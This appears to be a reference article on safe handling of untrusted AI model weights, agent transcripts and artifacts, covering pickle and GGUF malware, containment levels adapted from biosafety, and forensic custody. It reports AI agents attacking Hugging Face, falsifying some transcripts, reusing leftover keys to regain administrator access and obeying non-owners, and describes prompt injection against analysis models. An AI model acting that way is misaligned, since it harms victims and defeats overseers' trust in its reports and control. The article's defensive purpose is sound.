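# Safe handling of weights, outputs and artifacts from untrusted or adversarial AI systems

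## What counts as an untrusted AI artifact and how it can harm those who study it

An AI artifact is any part or product of an AI system, including its weights (the numbers produced by training), the files that hold them, accompanying code, the text the system wrote, its logs, and the files its agents created. An artifact is untrusted when the person studying it cannot vouch for where it came from or how it will behave. For example, incident responders might find a language model on an intruder's server, government evaluators might receive a leaked model, and safety researchers might need to investigate their own company's system after it does something it should not have done. All of them may have to open the suspect artifact, and often run it.

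The work has few settled methods. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces of AI systems available to criminal investigators and concludes that many of them have no established method of analysis.

### What a model is on disk

Most of the bytes in a language model store a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model does. A model with nine billion parameters has nine billion weights.

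The remaining parts are small. The configuration file gives the model's shape, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public library of models, calls this file the model's blueprint in its *Hub documentation*. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces. A chat template is a short program that joins the instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what.

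To produce a reply, a program called a runtime builds the layers that the configuration describes and fills them with the weights. It formats the conversation with the chat template, and the tokenizer turns the result into numbers. The model then computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The runtime picks one piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In this loop the model only computes numbers and can't open a file or a network connection, so what happens next depends on the software around it.

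Two common ways to package these parts are a Hugging Face repository, which stores them as separate files, and the GGUF format, which is popular for running models on one's own computer and puts nearly everything in one file.

| Part | In a repository | In a GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more `.safetensors` files, or older formats | The tensor data, which fills most of the file |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The metadata table near the start |
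| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and related files | The metadata table |
| Chat template | `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` | The metadata key `tokenizer.chat_template` |
| Code | Optional Python files | No standard place for it |

The optional Python files can serve a legitimate purpose. As *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains, a repository need not contain a complete description of the model's computation. The configuration lists settings, and the names of the tensors (the blocks into which the weights are divided) are only conventions that code must interpret. For a familiar type of model, that code comes with a standard library. The maker of an unusual model may have to supply it, and users then have to run a stranger's code to use the model.

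GGUF avoids that problem, but a GGUF file can still hide a program. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that runtimes read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so a file can load normally even with a whole Windows program attached to its end, as two uploads had in November 2026.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, such as a command line or a browser. The software that connects them is called a harness, and it also gives the model its instructions and memory. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Most harnesses save a transcript of the inputs, the model's written reasoning, each tool call and each result.

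The transcript is seldom alone. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions with it, and compared images of the disk before and after each action. Nearly everything specific to the agent turned up in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. It contained the following:

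- settings, with older copies that show how the operator had changed them
- API keys and login tokens for the model provider, and credentials for messaging accounts such as Telegram and WhatsApp
- text files describing the agent's persona and its user, and daily notes that serve as the agent's memory
- definitions of scheduled tasks, which the agent carries out with nobody present, and logs of past runs
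- full session transcripts, which Gruber and Hilgert rank as the richest evidence of all

Their inventory describes one version of one program on Linux, and an attacker's home-made harness may store its records elsewhere or keep none. The records also depend on the runtime. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, saves complete conversations with timestamps, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), whereas prompts typed into an interactive session may survive only in the computer's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off.

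There can be too much material for a person to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face that July. The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

### How people come to handle such material

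A leaked or stolen model is probably well made and free of traps set by its developer, but the copy may have passed through several unknown people, any of whom could have altered it. The developer can compare the copy with the original to find out. An outsider has to rely on indirect signs, such as the markings that, as Staeves and colleagues note, some companies leave by making a model memorise an artificial and abnormal data point.

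When investigators seize a model from an attacker, the attacker may have expected the seizure. The model is also likely to come with a harness and its records. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a system of 12 agents that a single operator used to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Seized material like this is evidence as well as a hazard, so precautions that alter it can make it less useful to investigators.

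A malicious upload is meant to lure people into downloading it, and sometimes it contains no model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays findings by the security company JFrog, describes a supposed Llama model that was really a credential-stealing program built by an AI agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent out data that included the agent's API key and a database password. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

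The danger in a developer's own misbehaving model is what it does when it runs, since the developer knows where the model came from and the file is presumably clean. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attacking agents and cut off its own researchers' access, so METR had to work from the records and could not question the model.

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, so that they can test detection methods on a model when they already know what it was trained to do. Such models are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. The researchers' main worry is that the file will lose its label and someone will mistake it for an ordinary model.

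Real cases mix these situations, since an attacker may well be running a stolen model or one downloaded from a public library. A hypothetical case will illustrate every step of the work. Responders to a network intrusion trace it to a rented server and recover two things from the disk: a GGUF file of about 5.4 GB, whose metadata describes a model with nine billion parameters, and 200 agent transcripts. The file size is plausible, because it comes to about 4.8 bits per weight, which is typical of a model compressed to run on modest hardware. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 18 GB. The responders know little else. The metadata may be false. The model may be a plain copy of a public one, a version trained not to refuse requests, or one with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only on a certain input. The transcripts may be incomplete, and they may contain passwords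 that still work.

### Five routes of harm

Weights do nothing while they are stored. The 5.4 GB file could sit on a disk for ten years without affecting the computer, even if the model had been trained to attack networks. A Windows program attached to the end of the file also stays inert until something extracts and starts it. Harm requires a further step, and each route to harm involves a different one, so a handler does not need the precautions for a step until they take it.

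**Code that runs when a file is loaded.** Loading a model saved in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code as well as copy numbers into memory. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter carries out to rebuild the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including ones that run shell commands. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that profiled the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a remote shell for the attacker. Safetensors, a format that holds only the weights' values, removes this danger from the weight file, but adoption has been slow. In March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file.

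A safe weight format also doesn't protect against Python files stored beside the weights. In the upload that JFrog analysed, the configuration pointed to the attacker's code, which ran before the loader read any weights if the user had enabled a setting that permits code from the repository. The responders' GGUF file has no such companion files, so an attacker's code could run only if the file were malformed to exploit a bug in the loader, or if a person or program ran code hidden in it.

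**Actions the model takes through tools.** A model can cause this kind of harm only while it is running, and only through the tools its harness provides. If it has a command line, it can do whatever the account it runs under can do. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands on the host. Those agents were not built as weapons, but the model in the hypothetical case probably was. The responders must choose between giving it tools, which could let it do damage, and withholding them, which may prevent it from showing the behaviour they most need to see.

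**Outputs that mislead or hijack a reader.** The 200 transcripts are outputs, so they can cause harm when someone reads them, even if nobody runs the model. A human reader may believe a false account of what an agent did, or paste a command from the text into a terminal. A model that reads the transcripts for the investigators (an analysis model) is also at risk of prompt injection, in which it treats text in the transcripts as instructions.

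This kind of harm can occur without a deliberate trap. METR had to use analysis models for much of its reading, and found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing, even describing a plainly deceptive act in innocuous terms. METR saw no sign that the analysis models were lying. Unintentional slant in a summary is harder to guard against than a hidden instruction, which reviewers could search for.

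**Outputs can carry faults into other software or models** when investigators reuse them. The responders might adapt an agent's scanning script for their own toolkit, or train a classifier on the 200 transcripts so that it recognises similar attacks. A flaw in the script then becomes a flaw in the toolkit, and any oddities in the transcripts can end up in the classifier's weights, where no one can see them by inspection. The damage may show up months later in a system whose users have never heard of the intrusion. This problem is common enough that Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to check whether any AI system that generated or labelled training data introduced errors.

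**Loss of the artifact to someone who will misuse it.** A thief can take the artifact from the first day, because copying a file does not require loading it. The harm depends on what the thief could have obtained elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 with tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed. If the responders' file is one of those, its theft would add almost nothing to what is already available. The theft would matter more if the file held weights stolen from a frontier developer. In the hypothetical case, the transcripts could easily be more dangerous than the weights, since they may record which attacks worked, on which machines, and with whose passwords.

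### Four older practices

Four established practices offer procedures for handling dangerous or doubtful things. Malware analysis is the study of hostile programs. Analysts examine the file without running it, then run it on an isolated machine and record what it does. They assume that the harm lies in the program's instructions and that somebody wrote those instructions for a purpose. Reverse engineering recovers the design of a finished product from the product itself, for example by turning machine code back into something a person can follow. Reverse engineers assume that the product has a design, with parts whose separate jobs a patient reader can tell apart. Biosafety governs laboratory work with organisms that can cause disease, and matches precautions to factors such as how the organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Its rules are written for a physical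 thing with fairly stable properties, which harms by exposure and which heat or disinfectant will destroy. Digital forensics secures evidence from computers in a form that a court will accept, usually by making an exact copy and examining only the copy. Examiners assume that the evidence cannot act on whoever reads it and that repeating an action on the same system will leave the same traces, although Gruber and Hilgert warn that an agent given identical inputs twice may leave different ones.

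## Deciding how much containment an artifact needs

Before the responders open anything from the rented server, they have to decide how careful to be. They could lose a machine or leak the evidence if they treat the 5.4 GB model file like any other download, but the strictest precautions could take months and require equipment they don't have. Biology laboratories make a similar choice whenever a sample arrives, and have been grading their precautions for about half a century.

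### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety has two easily confused scales, risk groups for grading organisms and biosafety levels for grading laboratories and the way people work in them.

Organisms in risk group 1 do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms, such as *Salmonella*, cause disease that is seldom serious and usually treatable. Group 3 organisms can kill, although a treatment or vaccine may exist. For group 4 organisms, such as Marburg virus, there is usually neither. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* summarizes groups 2, 3 and 4 for the college's staff as "Don't Touch It!", "Don't Breathe It!" and "Don't Do It!", respectively.

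*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is the standard American manual on biosafety levels. Each level includes the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical work | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching with harmless strains | Hand washing, no food or drink, clean work surfaces |
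| 2 | *Salmonella*, most hospital samples | Trained staff, restricted entry, gloves and eye protection, and a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that might splash or form a mist |
| 3 | Tuberculosis and other infections that spread through the air | All open work inside a cabinet, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| 4 | Marburg virus | A sealed zone or separate building, full-body suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out |

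Work with a risk group 3 organism often takes place in a level 3 laboratory, but St. Olaf College notes that the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" the risk groups. A risk assessment determines the level for each job.

The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in 2020, when its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* based precautions on a case-by-case assessment instead of the organism's risk group. WHO argues that the danger depends on the planned work, including the procedure and the concentration of the organism. It gives the example of COVID-19, for which people ran rapid tests outside laboratories but needed heightened precautions to grow live virus. WHO also considered cost. If every task with a group 3 organism requires a level 3 laboratory, a poor country may be unable to offer a simple diagnostic test that its staff could perform safely on an ordinary bench.

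The WHO system still has tiers. Every laboratory must meet core requirements. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a laboratory moves up to heightened control measures or maximum containment when its assessment shows that the core requirements won't be enough. The United States may be moving in the same direction. NIH's biosafety rules now cover research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. A draft policy in the agency's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards and relax them for low-risk work.

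### What the accident record shows

Evidence on how well laboratory precautions work comes from records of accidents, because a trial in which some laboratories skipped them would be unethical. The microbiologist Robert Pike collected 3,921 laboratory infections in a survey published in 1976, and fewer than a fifth were traced to a known accident. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause is still unknown or uncertain in many cases.

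When investigators do find a cause, it is usually human error. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, summarised in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, found 309 cases between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and 69.3% were associated with procedural errors by laboratory staff. Experience doesn't always prevent infection. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, mostly among highly educated people with years of practice. Six were caused by *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which laboratories commonly handle at level 2.

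The most secure laboratories have also had failures. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes of the SARS virus around the time of the 2003 epidemic: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four from a single level 3 laboratory in China.

Most accidents end without serious harm. American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, only 11 involved an infection, and none of those infections killed anyone or spread to another person.

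We can't tell from these numbers how much the levels help. The published lists rely on laboratories reporting their own accidents, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that none is complete. We can't compare accident rates either, because the number of level 3 laboratories in the world is unknown. Three-quarters of the escapes in the *Lancet Microbe* review involved group 3 organisms, but this is weak evidence against level 3 laboratories, because an escaped group 2 germ that gave someone a stomach upset would probably never reach a journal.

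The causes of the accidents are more useful to know than the number of them. If most accidents begin with someone getting a procedure wrong, a more secure room will prevent only some of them. For the responders, the equivalent mistakes would be mundane, such as leaving a network cable plugged in, dragging a file to the wrong machine, or losing the label on a copy. Rehearsing the work and having a second person watch it may help more than buying better equipment.

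### Existing ways to grade AI

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) grades containers for studying an advanced AI system as light, medium or heavy, depending on how much inconvenience the researchers will accept. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment allows modest extra costs, such as for independent real-time supervision, which the laboratory tests with drills. Heavy containment has to hold even against a superintelligent system. One example is to let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and to shuffle the answers before anyone sees them.

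Babcock and colleagues left the question of which systems need which grade of containment to later work, so a responder can't look up the answer. They did find that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They also noted that an air gap doesn't stop a system from interfering with the tests, monitoring or hardware on its own side of the gap.

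In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrowed numbered levels from biosafety. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first described both models and the safeguards around them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic has since moved away from the levels, as the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Under the current policy, an ASL is only a name for protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers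 to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

Anthropic's change resembles WHO's, but it is weaker evidence against levels than it looks, because Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was also motivated by not wanting to bind itself to strict measures that its competitors might ignore. Flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a company has met a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an earlier version of the policy gave specific requirements for ASL-2 in six categories, but described ASL-3, which already applied to the newest models, mostly through broad outcomes and examples.

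Even a precise ASL would be of limited use to the responders. It grades a developer's safeguards for a model the developer built and can test without time pressure, and those safeguards are mainly meant to prevent theft and dangerous misuse by customers.

Other proposals from 2026 grade AI hazards, biological capabilities or training data, but none was written for an individual examining an unidentified model file on a spare laptop. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes that US agencies define AI hazard levels modelled on biosafety levels and the categories used for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that safeguards matched those levels. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI capabilities into tiers by how they could be misused, who can get them and how severe the consequences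 would be. It rates genetic circuit design as a moderate risk because a design needs a lot of further work before it becomes dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, grade training data by how much it would add to a model's dangerous abilities.

### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

A microbiologist who identifies a sample can look up which species the organism infects, how it spreads and roughly how large a dose causes disease, and those facts will probably still be true next month. Identifying a model is much less helpful for deciding how much containment it needs, because the same weights may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous if the model can run commands.

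A new harness can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for something like this by requiring a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, even if nobody had trained a much larger one. Tests can also underestimate a model. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the effect was probably small. A responder who has only a weekend to test an unfamiliar model could easily do worse, so a poor score does not prove that the model is weak.

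Biology presents much of the same difficulty. WHO changed its manual because risk depends on the combination of organism and procedure. Replacing a chat window with an agent harness is a change of procedure, much like going from a swab test to growing the virus. One of Anthropic's current thresholds, which covers misaligned AI systems, similarly depends on how heavily people rely on a system and which sensitive assets it can reach, as well as what it can do.

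Containment can be graded even when a sample's contents are unknown. Hospital laboratories receive blood and swabs without knowing what is in them. They generally work at biosafety level 2 and move up if something suggests a more dangerous organism.

A virus escapes by accident, when a filter fails or someone carries it home, but a capable agent can search for exits, including ones that nobody in the laboratory had thought of. The containment level for a running agent therefore has to depend on how well the agent could attack its own container, which biological risk groups don't measure. Babcock and colleagues recommended alarms and several barriers of different kinds, so that a single bug would not open every barrier. This makes escape harder, but it doesn't establish how capable an agent the barriers can hold.

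A laboratory can notice a theft by counting its vials, but a stolen model file is still on the disk after the thief has copied it, and nobody can recall the copy.

Biosafety also relies on institutions that responders lack. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satire aimed at AI companies, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) points out that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. At many American institutions, a biosafety committee has to approve risky experiments, and NIH's draft policy would strengthen those committees. Precautions for AI artifacts will be weaker if the only person enforcing them is the investigator who wants to get on with the work.

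### A four-level scheme

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it against real incidents. It follows WHO's approach of grading each task, such as copying a file or running an agent, so the same artifact can need different containment levels for different tasks. The team asks three questions about each task.

| Question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
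|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can loading run code? | Nobody will load the file | The format holds only data, but the loader may have a bug | The format or its companion files can run code | Not used |
| How capable is the model with the tools it will have? | The model will not run | It can only produce text | It has tools, and is about as capable as models anyone can download | It has tools, and might find a new way out of a sandbox |
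| What would its loss cost? | Nothing, because the same thing is public | Some private information, or a modest advantage to a criminal | Working passwords or attack tools that are hard to get elsewhere | Abilities that even a rich and skilled attacker could not easily obtain |

The highest answer sets the containment level. When the team doesn't know an answer, it assumes the worst one the evidence leaves plausible and records what evidence would change that assumption. As in biosafety, each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

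| Level | Precautions added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work on a labelled copy, record its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and open it only in programs that display files without running them |
| 2 | A disposable machine with no network connection and no passwords on it, encrypted storage, and a list of who has access |
| 3 | Separate hardware, a second person who watches and can stop the work, a check on everything that leaves, and approval from someone outside the investigation |
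| 4 | Two people to unlock the artifact, no remote access, an attempt by outside experts to break the setup before anyone uses it, and senior approval for every run, with refusal as a real possibility |

Some precautions don't apply to every task. For example, nobody needs to monitor a file that is only being stored. The team can leave out a precaution if it records the reason and the person who approves the work agrees.

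This section uses four numbered levels, although both WHO and Anthropic have moved away from fixed lists. Anthropic was trying to write lists for models that did not exist yet, while responders are grading something they already have. A short list is easier for them to follow under pressure than an argument about risk, and easier for someone else to audit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls its own tiers a heuristic, not a validated scoring system, and the same is true of these levels.

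The weakest part of the scheme is the question about capability, because the team has to answer it before running the model. The number of parameters gives a rough idea, and so does the public model listed in the metadata as its base, if the metadata is accurate. Transcripts are better evidence because they record what the model did with the tools its operator gave it. But they show only the minimum it can do, since the operator may have used a poor harness or never asked for the hardest thing the model could do.

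### Three cases graded

| Artifact | Storing and inspecting | Loading, text only | Running with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Llama upload | 1 | 3 | No model to run |
| OpenAI research model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GGUF file from the rented server | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Anyone could download the credential-stealing program that posed as a Llama model, so losing a copy would do no further harm, and an analyst could read its files at level 1. Loading it requires level 3, because its configuration pointed to the attacker's code. Once the analyst establishes that it contains no working model, it can be handled as ordinary malware, with no need to assess a model's capabilities.

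The research model behind most of OpenAI's attacking agents in July 2026 belongs at level 4 even in storage, because a thief would gain an unreleased model that has attacked another company's systems and comes from a leading developer. OpenAI locked the model away, which is the strictest option at that level because the model is not run.

In the hypothetical case, the responders can copy and inspect the GGUF file at level 2. They don't yet know whether it is a public model, although a nine-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a leading developer's best. If its hash matches a published file, inspection drops to level 1. Loading the model to produce text stays at level 2, because the loader could have a bug. Giving the model a command line requires level 3. If the transcripts showed it discovering a new vulnerability on its own, running it with tools would require level 4.

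The 200 transcripts need a separate grade, which is initially higher than the model's. They may contain passwords that still work, so even reading them is level 3. Once the victims change those passwords, the transcripts drop to level 2, although the files are unchanged. The closest equivalent in biology is probably a vaccine, which makes an organism less dangerous to handle by protecting the people it could infect. The grade returns to 3 if the responders give the transcripts to an analysis model with tools, because they would then be running an agent on text that an attacker may have written.

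WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* ends its five-step risk assessment with a review, which the responders will need more than most laboratories do. Suppose they have questioned the model for a week at level 2, and a colleague adds a small script that lets it run Python to check its arithmetic. The file and its hash are unchanged, but the work has moved to level 3 because the model now has a tool.

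## Taking custody of weights and logs

The responders will handle the model file at level 2 and the transcripts at level 3. They now have to get both off the rented server in a way that lets them show, perhaps a year later in court, that the files they studied are the ones the intruder left. Most of the digital forensics routine for this works on AI artifacts without changes, and the main difference is what to collect.

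### The routine

Two guides that predate large language models describe the routine. The American standards institute NIST published its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* in 2006, and ISO/IEC published the international equivalent, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence*, in 2012. The ISO/IEC guide names hard drives, phones and CCTV among the devices it covers.

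The first step is to isolate the machine so that nobody can change it remotely. In an office, someone unplugs the network cable. For a rented server, the hosting company has to block the traffic. Even then, a running agent could keep writing to the disk, and a scheduled task could start another agent. If the server is a virtual machine, the company can pause it, which stops both and preserves the contents of memory.

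The next step is to capture the machine's memory before shutting it down, because the memory may hold prompts, passwords and the model itself. A snapshot of a paused virtual machine usually leaves out the memory on a graphics processor (GPU), so if the model was running on one, someone has to capture the GPU memory separately before the pause.

Then the responders copy the disk. A bit stream image copies every bit, including deleted files that haven't been overwritten, whereas an ordinary backup copies only the files the system lists. Examiners make the image through a write blocker, a device or program that lets a computer read a disk but not write to it. Without one, looking at files can change their last-opened times. The responders have no physical disk to plug in, so the nearest equivalent is the hosting company's snapshot, attached as read-only. Their notes should mention that they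 relied on the company's tools.

They check the copy by comparing its hash with the hash of the original. SHA-256, the usual function today, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one weight out of nine billion would produce a completely different hash. When NIST wrote its guide, collections of known files typically used the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so neither function is safe when an attacker may have prepared the file.

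NIST recommends keeping a master copy in storage and analyzing a working copy. Everyone who handles either copy records their name, the time and what they did in a chain-of-custody log.

### The record for the rented server

The responders' list of evidence, or manifest, might look like this, with the hashes shortened and invented.

| Item | Where it came from | Size | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
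| 001 Memory capture | Hosting company's snapshot | 32 GB | `4be1…90c7` |
| 002 Disk image | Hosting company's snapshot | 160 GB | `d07a…3f15` |
| 003 GGUF model file | Extracted from 002 | 5.4 GB | `81c6…e2b8` |
| 004 to 203 Transcripts | Extracted from 002 | 200 files | A separate line and hash for each |

The custody log begins on the same day.

| Time | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Responder A | Asked the hosting company to block traffic and pause the server |
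| 10:55 | Responder A | Received 001 and 002, and matched both hashes to the company's |
| 13:10 | Responder B | Made a working copy of 002 and sealed the master |
| 14:30 | Responder B | Extracted 003 to 203 from the working copy, without opening them |
| 15:05 | Responder A | Signed the manifest |

The hash of the disk image covers everything on the disk, but someone who receives only one transcript can't use it to verify that file. Hashing each file separately lets the responders share a single file, or withhold one that contains a victim's medical records, and still prove that the files they share are intact.

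Anyone who can replace a file could also replace a hash stored beside it, so responder A signs the manifest. The signature is a number computed from the manifest with a private key that only A holds, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check whether the manifest has changed since A signed it.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone first hashed it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a transcript hashed after it was falsified would still match its hash.

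### What to collect besides the weights

The responders can't reproduce what happened on the server from the model file alone, because the behaviour also depended on the harness and on the sampling settings, which control how the runtime picks each piece of text. One of these settings, temperature, controls how often the runtime picks an unlikely piece.

These settings are easy to overlook because they may exist only in the command that started the program. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* describes tests with llama.cpp, a widely used runtime for GGUF files. On Linux and Windows, the command history preserved the full launch command, including the path to the model, the temperature and any prompt included in it, but an intruder can quickly erase that history. LM Studio keeps more records, including saved presets with the operator's instructions to the model.

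Fine-tuned weights can also be stored in a separate file called an adapter, or often a LoRA, after the method that produces it. The runtime combines this small set of extra weights with the main model when the model loads. An adapter can remove a model's refusals or give it a new specialty, so the GGUF file's hash might match a harmless public model even though the intruder was running that model with an adapter. The responders should search the disk image for adapters, check whether the launch command names one, and record the result even if they find none.

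The transcripts may not come from the recovered model, because many harnesses can use an API key to send requests to a commercial model over the internet. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) repeated each of a set of user actions at least 50 times in several popular applications and recorded which files changed. It warns that a local application using an API key usually stores the conversation itself and resends the history with every request, so the provider may have kept nothing. Some providers keep logs temporarily. A guide to the evidence on OpenAI's platforms, announced in Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026), covers how quickly the data expire and which logs a customer must switch on before an incident. If the transcripts name a commercial model, the responders should ask its provider that day to preserve the records.

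### Models that exist only in memory

Sometimes the disk holds no readable model file, because the operator encrypted it or loaded the model from another machine. A running model still has to be in memory in usable form.

In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) present the first tool to recover a neural network from memory captures and run it again. They had in mind systems such as self-driving cars, which may keep learning after they leave the factory. The model involved in a crash can then differ from the manufacturer's copy.

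A GPU stores weights as one long run of numbers, with nothing to mark where each layer begins. The layer boundaries are recorded in the computer's main memory. The tool, AiP, first finds the Python object that represents the whole model. It follows that object's references to each layer, and from there to the addresses of the weights on the GPU. It discards leftover objects that have the right shape but broken references, then rebuilds the model on the investigator's machine. An investigator therefore needs captures of both memories, taken close together in time.

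AiP recovered all 30 models in the test, and each scored exactly as well after recovery as before. Recovery took between about a minute and six hours per model. But these were small networks that classified images or film reviews. The largest had 94.6 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the model on the rented server.

In *Achieving Zen*, a later paper from the same group, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) point out that weights are of little use without the code that runs them, which makers of custom models often rewrite. Their tool, ZEN, recovers both. In one example, it picked out the 342 functions that belonged to the model from 59,054 in memory. ZEN then finds the closest model in a library of known ones and patches that model's code to match the recovered model. It recovered all 21 models in the test, including Llama 3, and got them running again.

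Both tools need a complete memory capture, which hardware memory encryption on the server could prevent. They are also built for Python systems, and the intruder probably ran the GGUF file with llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++. Extending ZEN to such programs would take more engineering. These limits matter little to the responders because they already have the file.

A memory capture can also help identify a model. *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on shared GPUs, copied the weights of running models with about seven billion parameters in roughly a minute and a half each. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, were enough to tell which public family a fine-tuned model came from. A hash can't do this, because any fine-tuning changes it completely. But the models took up about 16 GB each, so the result may not hold for weights compressed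 as heavily as the responders' file.

### What a developer's signature proves

Developers can sign models the same way responder A signed the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. It hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an account such as an email address.

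A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the signer trained the model or that the model is safe. A developer whose training data had been poisoned would sign a backdoored model in good faith, and a criminal can sign a malicious upload with their own key. The check is useful only if the recipient already knows whose signature to expect.

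Converting a public model, for example by compressing it, also invalidates the original developer's signature, even if the conversion was honest. Responders can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing signature.

### Locking weights away or studying them

Once the evidence is in storage, the need to secure it conflicts with the need to study it. OpenAI prioritized security for the research model behind most of its July 2026 incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had locked down the weights of the whole model family by July 23, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

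What a thief would gain was a good reason to do this. Copies are also hard to track down. On July 29, for example, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family, which was little used. The incident also showed that leftover material can be dangerous if other AI systems can reach it. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and forging code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

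METR's investigators could read what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but they couldn't restart that agent with one message removed to see whether it would still have joined. Without such experiments, an investigator has to infer causes from the agent's own account of its reasons. Outsiders also have to take the developer's word for anything they could check only by running the model.

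METR's access to the records suggests how supervised study might work. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back. After they reported gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI gave them a fuller set on the last visit. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, could redact confidential information, and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR also admits that it took into account its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

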